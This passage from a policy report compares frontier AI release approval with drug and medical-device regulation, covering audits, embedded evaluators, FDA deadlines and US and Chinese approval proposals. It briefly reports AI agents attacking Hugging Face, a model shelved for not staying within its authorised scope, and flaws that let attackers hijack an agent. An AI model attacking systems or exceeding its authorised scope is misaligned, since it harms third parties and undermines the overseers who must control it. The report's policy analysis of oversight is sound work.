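From 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice. It never tested the implants or examined the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before these visits. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors searched the factory and found the silicone. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

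TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and there is no good evidence that it knew about the fraud. But an honest tester can still miss fraud. An inspector who compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold would probably have seen that the figures didn't match. The EU court ruled in 2017 that the rules didn't generally require such checks or surprise visits, although a notified body had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European law now requires unannounced inspections, but they can be up to five years apart.

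An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's list of training runs with the records of its data centres. A large amount of unexplained computing might mean the developer had trained a model without telling anyone.

### Signs of a weak audit

These cases suggest that repeat business is a warning sign in an audit contract, particularly if one client provides much of the tester's income or also buys consulting from it. A fee too low to pay for the work is another. Someone reading an audit report should also find out what the tester asked to see and didn't get, whether the company knew in advance when the tester was coming, and who could change or block the report.

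The results can reveal that an audit was dishonest, as they did in Gujarat. Suppose the law bars a model from sale if it completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and auditors keep reporting scores of 17%, 18% and 19%. Developers might be deliberately stopping just short of the limit, which is legal, or the auditors might be adjusting the scores. A regulator could find out which by repeating some of the tests.

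Staff who move between testers and developers are another concern. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, even if the developer doesn't pay for the testing.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest things to public testers of frontier models. In 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

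Their work has led to fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the computer the agent was using about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

Both institutes are independent of the developers they test, but they depend on those developers for access and can't block a release. The June 2026 executive order didn't change this, since its scheme for government scrutiny before release was also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The main weakness for a regulator is that a developer with something to hide can decline the test.

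### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators used to get access to a model only shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on things an outsider can't check by testing the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy it runs. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is seeking such work, but the attack in July is good evidence for the conclusion.

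In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

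These terms are much better than those METR had for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered them at first. Reuters reported the same week, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that what a company considers a trade secret can also matter for judging a model's risks, so the ban on architecture details could hide something important.

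METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A regulator should therefore ask which tier a review came from before giving it any weight.

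Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. That is sensible, but evaluators can have other conflicts of interest. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a large partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. An unfavourable evaluation from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. METR has less of a conflict. It says it doesn't accept payment from developers for evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits.

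UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and hasn't given anyone outside the company the power to keep it there.

OpenAI had also let outside evaluators in by November, so both developers had kept their September pledges to some extent by early December. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI are more useful evidence, because evaluators who saw only what OpenAI chose to show would probably have missed them.

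### The White House Accord

The heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Under its terms, each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an independent auditor. A committee of the company's board then reviews compliance. The Accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring quote Trump as calling it "self-policing".

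Two months later, the companies had produced little beyond deadlines. On 3 December the White House said they had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January.

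The order of those deadlines is odd, because the auditors could start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards to audit against. The choice of auditor matters even more. A company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory before the experiment, except that the factory faced a regulator who could shut it down.

### Audits in state law

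State legislators have also taken up outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, as European device makers could. The attorney general would therefore have to be willing to revoke licences. If a lenient certifier approved a dangerous model, people it harmed might find it harder to win compensation than if nobody had certified the model.

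The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected complaints of misconduct. This would help a regulator notice an auditor with a bad record, but it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring that auditor.

Neither California bill became law in 2025, and California laws passed in 2026 normally take effect in January 2027. So neither bill could have led to an audit by early December.

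### Private auditors or public ones?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller system of private audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Their findings would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for example if the developer changed the model.

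The paper grades audits by how far a reader can rely on them. At the first of its four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine more of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so today's AI auditors could be fooled much as TÜV Rheinland was.

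To keep the auditors honest, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from a developer. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. This body is modelled on the board that the United States set up in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee company accountants. But Duflo and colleagues point out that companies still chose and paid their accountants under that reform, and that Congress rejected compulsory rotation even though three former heads of the financial regulator supported it.

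Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, but the evidence from Gujarat justifies going further and paying and assigning auditors centrally from the start. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR and Apollo Research. They may therefore have a professional interest in a private market, though they are also among the few people who know what the work involves.

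Stein and colleagues would give governments a larger role. In the industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the risks were severe and poorly understood, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. They think this may well be true of frontier AI. They would therefore involve public bodies directly in the most sensitive tests, such as examining a model's internal workings for dangers to national security. Under public supervision, private auditors could check company procedures and most security, and test models with standard sets of questions.

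The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. For instance, it counts aviation as a field with heavy public involvement, despite the 737 MAX crashes. So it is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation gave between 600 and 900 people. Anthropic alone has since taken in more than $25 billion in nine months, so the same method would now give a far larger number. That number would probably be too large, because the amount of audit work depends more on the number of developers and models than on what customers pay for them.

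Finding staff for public testing would be harder than paying for it, because a government would have to compete for them with the companies they were supposed to check. If 500 staff cost $400,000 each, the total would be $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter. A levy on developers could cover this, much as user fees help to pay for drug reviews.

A regulator could start with existing evaluators but appoint them itself. It could assign one to work inside Larch's developer for two years, pay that evaluator from the levy, and have a small public team repeat a fifth of the evaluator's tests in unannounced visits. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, the assignment would not be very random, and the two teams might well include former colleagues. The public team should therefore report separately to the regulator before seeing the evaluator's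 conclusions.

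## Deciding on release: errors of haste and of delay

After testing, a drug reviewer can approve the product, refuse it, ask for more data, or approve it on condition that the sponsor completes further studies. The FDA uses the same document, called a complete response letter, to refuse a drug and to ask for more data. AstraZeneca received one for a version of its lupus drug Saphnelo that is injected under the skin. The company had sent a corrected dataset late in the review because the original contained errors, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca’s Saphnelo data*. The FDA asked for a corrected trial report, the raw data and an explanation of how the errors occurred.

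Asking for more data is usually the safest choice for the reviewer personally, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can hire lawyers, whereas nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Companies that disagree with a reviewer often have to give in or start a slow and expensive appeal, according to a report by the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health policy. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to demand only the minimum necessary information from makers of medical devices, and the report suggests considering the same principle for other products.

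### Deadlines and user fees

The FDA had no effective deadline for reviewing a drug until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, companies pay the agency a fee to review their applications. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised in return to decide on 90% of applications within a target time. For standard drugs, the target was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

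Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale by default if the agency missed its deadline. That is no longer the case, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that an agency that misses the deadline risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. They point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and the punishment comes quickly, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear and may never be traced to the hurry.

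These fees covered 77% of what the FDA spent on reviewing drugs in the 2025 financial year, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current arrangement expires in September 2027. The AI Now Institute warns that the companies paying the fees have leverage over the FDA because it must regularly present its budgets to them.

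Two details of the scheme limit that leverage. A company owes its application fee when it applies, so it can't make payment depend on the FDA's decision. Congress also sets the formula for each year's total fee revenue, and the FDA sets individual fees to reach that total, so approving another drug doesn't bring the agency more money. A levy on AI developers should have both features.

### Were the hurried approvals less safe?

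*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008, compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the strongest the FDA can require on a label, compared with 3% of the others.

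The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. One of its officials also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

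Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were in the wrong group, the correct percentages would be about 11% and 7%, rather than 15% and 5%. The result could therefore depend on how a handful of drugs were labelled and dated.

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues, which covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, is much more convincing about timing. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it, a pattern that is hard to explain on medical grounds.

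On safety, the paper reports that approval in the two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. It suggests that officials may have run out of time to discuss labels and other ways to manage a drug's risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in the paper's data and identified factors it had omitted that could explain the link. After they corrected for these, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wasn't a neutral judge, but neither was Carpenter by then. Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions, but it is still an open question whether they also made those decisions worse.

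The agency is now trying to review much faster. Under a pilot scheme, companies with a special voucher can get a review in one to two months. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calls that time dangerously short and objects to political appointees taking part in the reviews.

The 60-day review suggested earlier for Larch would be about as short. An AI regulator needs a deadline, because otherwise it could refuse a model by never answering. But the clock should stop if the developer changes the model or corrects its data, and the regulator's budget should not depend on meeting the deadline. The regulator could also publish how long each decision took, so that outsiders can check whether decisions bunch up just before the deadline.

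### Approval now, proof later

Accelerated approval allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious condition on weaker evidence, provided the company then runs a confirmatory trial. The agency created it in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. The early evidence is usually a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that officials consider reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or better. Such predictions can fail, as they did with heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients.

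The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and half of these had become full approvals after a median of 3.2 years, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). The drugs typically reach patients about three years earlier than they otherwise would. But companies withdraw 15% to 20% of them after confirmatory trials fail to show a benefit, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

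Counting only withdrawals makes the results of accelerated approval look better than they are. Advisory Board (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. By the end of the study, the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, companies had withdrawn ten and seven were still pending. But only 20 of the 46 had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or better, so at least nine received full approval without that evidence.

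Many confirmatory trials are also late. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion date. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives more recent figures for cancer drugs approved on trials without a control group. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 (27%) had passed their deadline. By August 2025, 23 drugs of this kind had left the market, after five years on average and ten in one case.

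A company already selling a drug before full approval has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that won full approval and found that the most beneficial tended to win it fastest. This doesn't prove that companies stall trials of weaker drugs, since a trial of a very good drug can finish sooner because the benefit is obvious. Still, a long delay should make doctors suspicious of the drug.

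Patients can be hard to recruit too, because they may not risk being assigned to the control group when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval makes recruitment easier. Full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running and 4.9 years when it started afterwards, according to FDA data in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require trials to start early, made companies report progress every 180 days and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw drugs. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median time to full approval has fallen from 4.3 years to 2.3 over the life of the scheme.

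An agency can also use conditional approval to rescue a failed application. Congressional investigators raised this possibility with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with conflicting trial results, which Biogen launched at $56,000 a year. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the approval. An agency can also bypass the conditional route. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* complain that the FDA increasingly gives cancer drugs regular approval based on surrogate measures, without requiring companies to confirm the benefit later.

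A frontier model could have conditional approval only if the follow-up were far quicker, since the model might be obsolete long before a three-year trial finished. Larch's regulator could accept benchmark scores as a surrogate and allow a limited release for six months. The developer would have to recruit participants for an uplift trial before the release, and permission would end automatically unless the trial produced good enough results in time. A late trial would then hurt the developer, whereas under accelerated approval it mostly hurts patients and insurers.

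### What delay costs

The classic case against strict approval is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. After Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that their drugs worked, the number of wholly new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed most of the fall to it. If doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962, demand should have fallen once they learned better, but he found little sign of this. He estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

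Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall around 1959, before the law, and that it also fell abroad. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in those years, and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but smaller than the sixfold increase that the American figures alone suggest.

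The assumption about doctors is harder to defend. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected in 1975 that demand is a poor guide to whether drugs work. A doctor whose patients recover after taking a useless pill cannot easily tell that they would have recovered without it. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

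There is better evidence that faster decisions save lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients, or about three and a half months each, which matters a great deal to someone with advanced cancer. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the quicker reviews under the user-fee law gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs approved in that period and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, even on extreme assumptions.

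These totals depend on some generous choices. Philipson and colleagues measured the gain in dollars and converted it into years of life, and their figure for harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Patients also lose time when a drug approved in haste turns out to be no better than the existing treatment. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on three cancer drugs that had accelerated approval until their trials failed. During that time, more than a quarter of patients with certain cancers received one of them instead of standard care. Still, the calculations make it hard to argue that a slower FDA would automatically be safer for patients.

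How much of this applies to AI depends on who is waiting and what they can use in the meantime. The FDA reserves accelerated approval for serious diseases with few treatments, where a patient who waits may die. Most customers waiting for Larch could keep using the previous model, so they would miss only Larch's improvements over it. The loss would be greater for a hospital that needed to fix security flaws before attackers found them, or for a laboratory whose research Larch would speed up. A regulator could give such users early access, under restrictions, without allowing a general release.

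### Who can afford approval?

The application fee itself keeps out few drug companies. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in the 2027 financial year, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, but a small business can have it waived for its first application. In 2025 about 43% of applications, weighted by the fee they would have owed, were exempt, mostly because the drugs were for rare diseases. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when talks on the next renewal of the fees began, nevertheless wanted to lower them to reduce the barrier for small companies and inventors, RAPS reported.

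Trials cost far more than the fee, and Carpenter and Ezell call them the main expense of approval regulation. The best-known evidence on which companies they hurt is Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), which found that the research productivity of smaller American drug companies collapsed after the 1962 law. Larger companies suffered less, and gained more from reduced competition than they lost in research. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that accelerated approval lets small biotechnology companies start earning before their money runs out, so the design of an approval rule matters as well as its strictness.

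Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent about 34% longer (roughly seven months) under FDA review than later devices of the same type. It also found that small companies were less likely to be first.

Both effects could appear with frontier models. Anthropic could easily afford the testing, but it might take up a large part of a start-up's budget. Exempting developers below a computing threshold would protect most start-ups until they tried to compete at the frontier, when competition would matter most. A regulator could help small developers by publishing its methods after each review and paying for their tests out of the levy. It shouldn't accept weaker evidence from them, because the damage a dangerous agent does doesn't depend on who trained it.

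### Approval as a reason to buy

Defenders of approval reply that it can make a market larger. The argument goes back to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose half of all new drugs work and are worth $100 to a patient, the other half are worthless, and nobody can tell them apart. Patients will pay at most $50. If a drug that works costs $60 to develop and make, no honest company will make it, even though it is worth $40 more to patients than it costs. A trusted test that costs less than $40 per patient would bring those drugs to market.

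Insurers rely on the FDA's evaluations when they decide what to cover, and doctors rely on them when they write guidelines and prescriptions, as Ramachandran (2025) told the US Senate. AI Now argues that the agency turned a trade full of snake-oil salesmen into a market that attracts patients from around the world. Requiring approval also gave companies a reason to find out how their drugs worked, since they couldn't sell them without the evidence.

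This weakens Peltzman's calculation, because he measured what buyers lost from having fewer drugs and gave little weight to what they gained from being able to trust the rest. But it doesn't show that approval must be compulsory. A voluntary seal could also reassure buyers if they could tell a strict certifier from a lenient one.

The argument that approval gives buyers confidence is weaker for frontier models than for drugs. A programmer can tell within a week whether a model writes good code, and Anthropic has found plenty of customers without regulatory approval. Buyers have more trouble judging rare failures, such as an agent that deletes a company's records once in 50,000 tasks, and a bank might well pay more for a model that a trusted regulator had checked. It has much less reason to pay for assurance that the same model won't help a stranger make a virus. Approval would mainly reassure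 customers about harm to themselves, although the strongest reason for requiring it is to prevent harm to everybody else.

Carpenter and Ezell describe a separate incentive that should work well for AI. Drug companies make most of their money from new products and will need the FDA's permission to sell the next one, so even a rich company has a strong reason to behave well. Frontier developers depend on new models even more, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

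### Developers as their own reviewers

At present each developer decides on its own releases. Anthropic sets out its rules for these decisions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

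The change makes sense from Anthropic's position. Holding back a model might, for example, cost a developer $1 billion if its rivals wait too and $5 billion if they don't. If the developer is willing to give up $2 billion to prevent the harm, it will wait only if its rivals do. But its rivals can reason in the same way. If two developers with this policy are about level, neither has a significant lead and so neither pauses, even though the pressure to cut corners is strongest then. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

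The case shows that a company can drop a voluntary promise before it is tested. It doesn't show that Anthropic has released anything it would have held back under the old policy. About six weeks after the change, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, so it could still hold back a model. The case also doesn't show what Anthropic would do under a rule that bound its rivals too, though the wording of the new policy suggests that it would find waiting much easier.

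OpenAI's decision in September 2026 looks more like a drug regulator's refusal. The company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). So internal tests can find a fault serious enough to make a developer hold back its own product, even under heavy competitive pressure.

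But this was a fairly easy case for self-restraint. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their own computers, so the model was a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also had more reason to avoid an embarrassing failure, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Restraint is harder when customers love a model and it mainly endangers other people. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that case because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI released it that same month but withheld the strongest hacking features. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it while standing to profit from the release.

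Shelving a release also doesn't determine what happens to the model inside the company, where the July attack began. By the end of November, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or accepted more of the risk.

We can't tell from two well-publicised cases how often developers make the wrong decision about a release. The public hears when a company holds back a model, but seldom when it releases one despite staff concerns. Carpenter could study hurried drug approvals, and the FDA could contest his findings, because both had the dates and later history of more than 300 drugs. An AI regulator could start a similar record, even before it had the power to refuse a release, by requiring developers to file each decision with the test results, the planned launch date and any staff objections. If objections tended to be withdrawn in the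 last week before a launch, the regulator could examine those decisions first.

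## Approval powers proposed or enacted for frontier AI

In early December 2026, no American law let an official block the release of a frontier model. China had rules that came close to requiring approval, and members of Congress had written at least half a dozen bills or drafts that would give someone the power to refuse it. The weakest American scheme lets developers show the government their models voluntarily, while the strongest would require them to get permission before starting work.

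### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme and a classified set of benchmarks, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it in May after Trump objected that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

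Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order sets no penalty for staying out, though Arnold & Porter note that agencies could still create incentives to join.

Because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders can't easily tell how the scheme works in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers act as if they need the government's view before a launch, although a developer that ignored the NSA would not be breaking the order.

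A bill for an AI Safety Board would have provided access 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in September.

### Proposals that let a model out unless somebody acts

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Department of Commerce would still have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

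This puts the burden of proof on the government. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so if OpenAI had planned to release the same agents a month later, Commerce would have had to convince the judge that they might soon do something much worse. If Carpenter and Ezell are right that nobody can yet estimate the probability of such events, Commerce would usually lose.

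The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over what the department asked for, including the weights. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer would comply by taking part, however badly its model performed. The department would use the results in a plan for permanent oversight, which it would have to submit to Congress within 360 days.

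The minimum penalty for deploying without taking part is $1 million a day. That is roughly half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which was about $184 million a day.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill based on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. They were considering whether the government should also be able to block certain unsafe models, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the extent of this power was still under discussion and that nobody had published a text.

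Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to require developers to prove they have taken reasonable precautions, which would shift part of the burden to them. But a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still have a dangerous model, just as a drug company can run a flawless trial of a drug that turns out to be harmful.

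The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require a developer to give the NSA its model and information about training, safety tests and release plans before first release and again after any substantial modification. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

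A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

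Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If a new generation of models appears about every six months, developers could release three generations before the main rules applied.

### Proposals that require a yes

The MONITOR Act is much closer to drug law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers of advanced models would need a licence from a new regulator in the Commerce Department for each release, and independent organisations would do the testing.

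Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would require developers to get authorisation from a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop a qualifying model, and separate approval to deploy it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Companies would also have to suspend advanced work until the regulator had set its requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

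The bill permanently bans superintelligence, so no approval would be available for it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The ban might cover models already on sale if any one of these abilities were enough, but if all of them were required, a developer could avoid the ban by removing one.

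Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define an "AI company". A ten-year charter may also suit an AI developer less well than a bank, because the developer's main product can change twice a year.

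### Does China already require approval?

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

On paper, this looks more like registration than approval. A draft from April 2023 required providers to apply for the assessment before offering the service, but the final Article 17 dropped that wording. The algorithm rules it refers to let a company file up to ten working days after launch, and require officials to issue a filing number within 30 working days if the papers are complete. Article 23 separately covers services that need a licence under another law, so the drafters evidently distinguished licensing from filing.

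In practice, companies wait for permission. Baidu kept its chatbot Ernie in limited testing for months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, once the regulator had cleared it. A 2024 technical standard sets out what companies must show. For example, at least 90% of answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

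The Chinese system therefore amounts to approval regulation for public chatbots, even though the law calls it filing. Companies have still been able to launch them, and the regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, such as content that threatens state power or discriminates against people. Article 2 also excludes models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so an accident like OpenAI's in July would fall outside the Measures. China's experience shows that a government can make developers wait for approval, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can judge whether an agent is safe.

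### What happens if the authority says nothing

The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Who bears the burden of proof | If the authority is silent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
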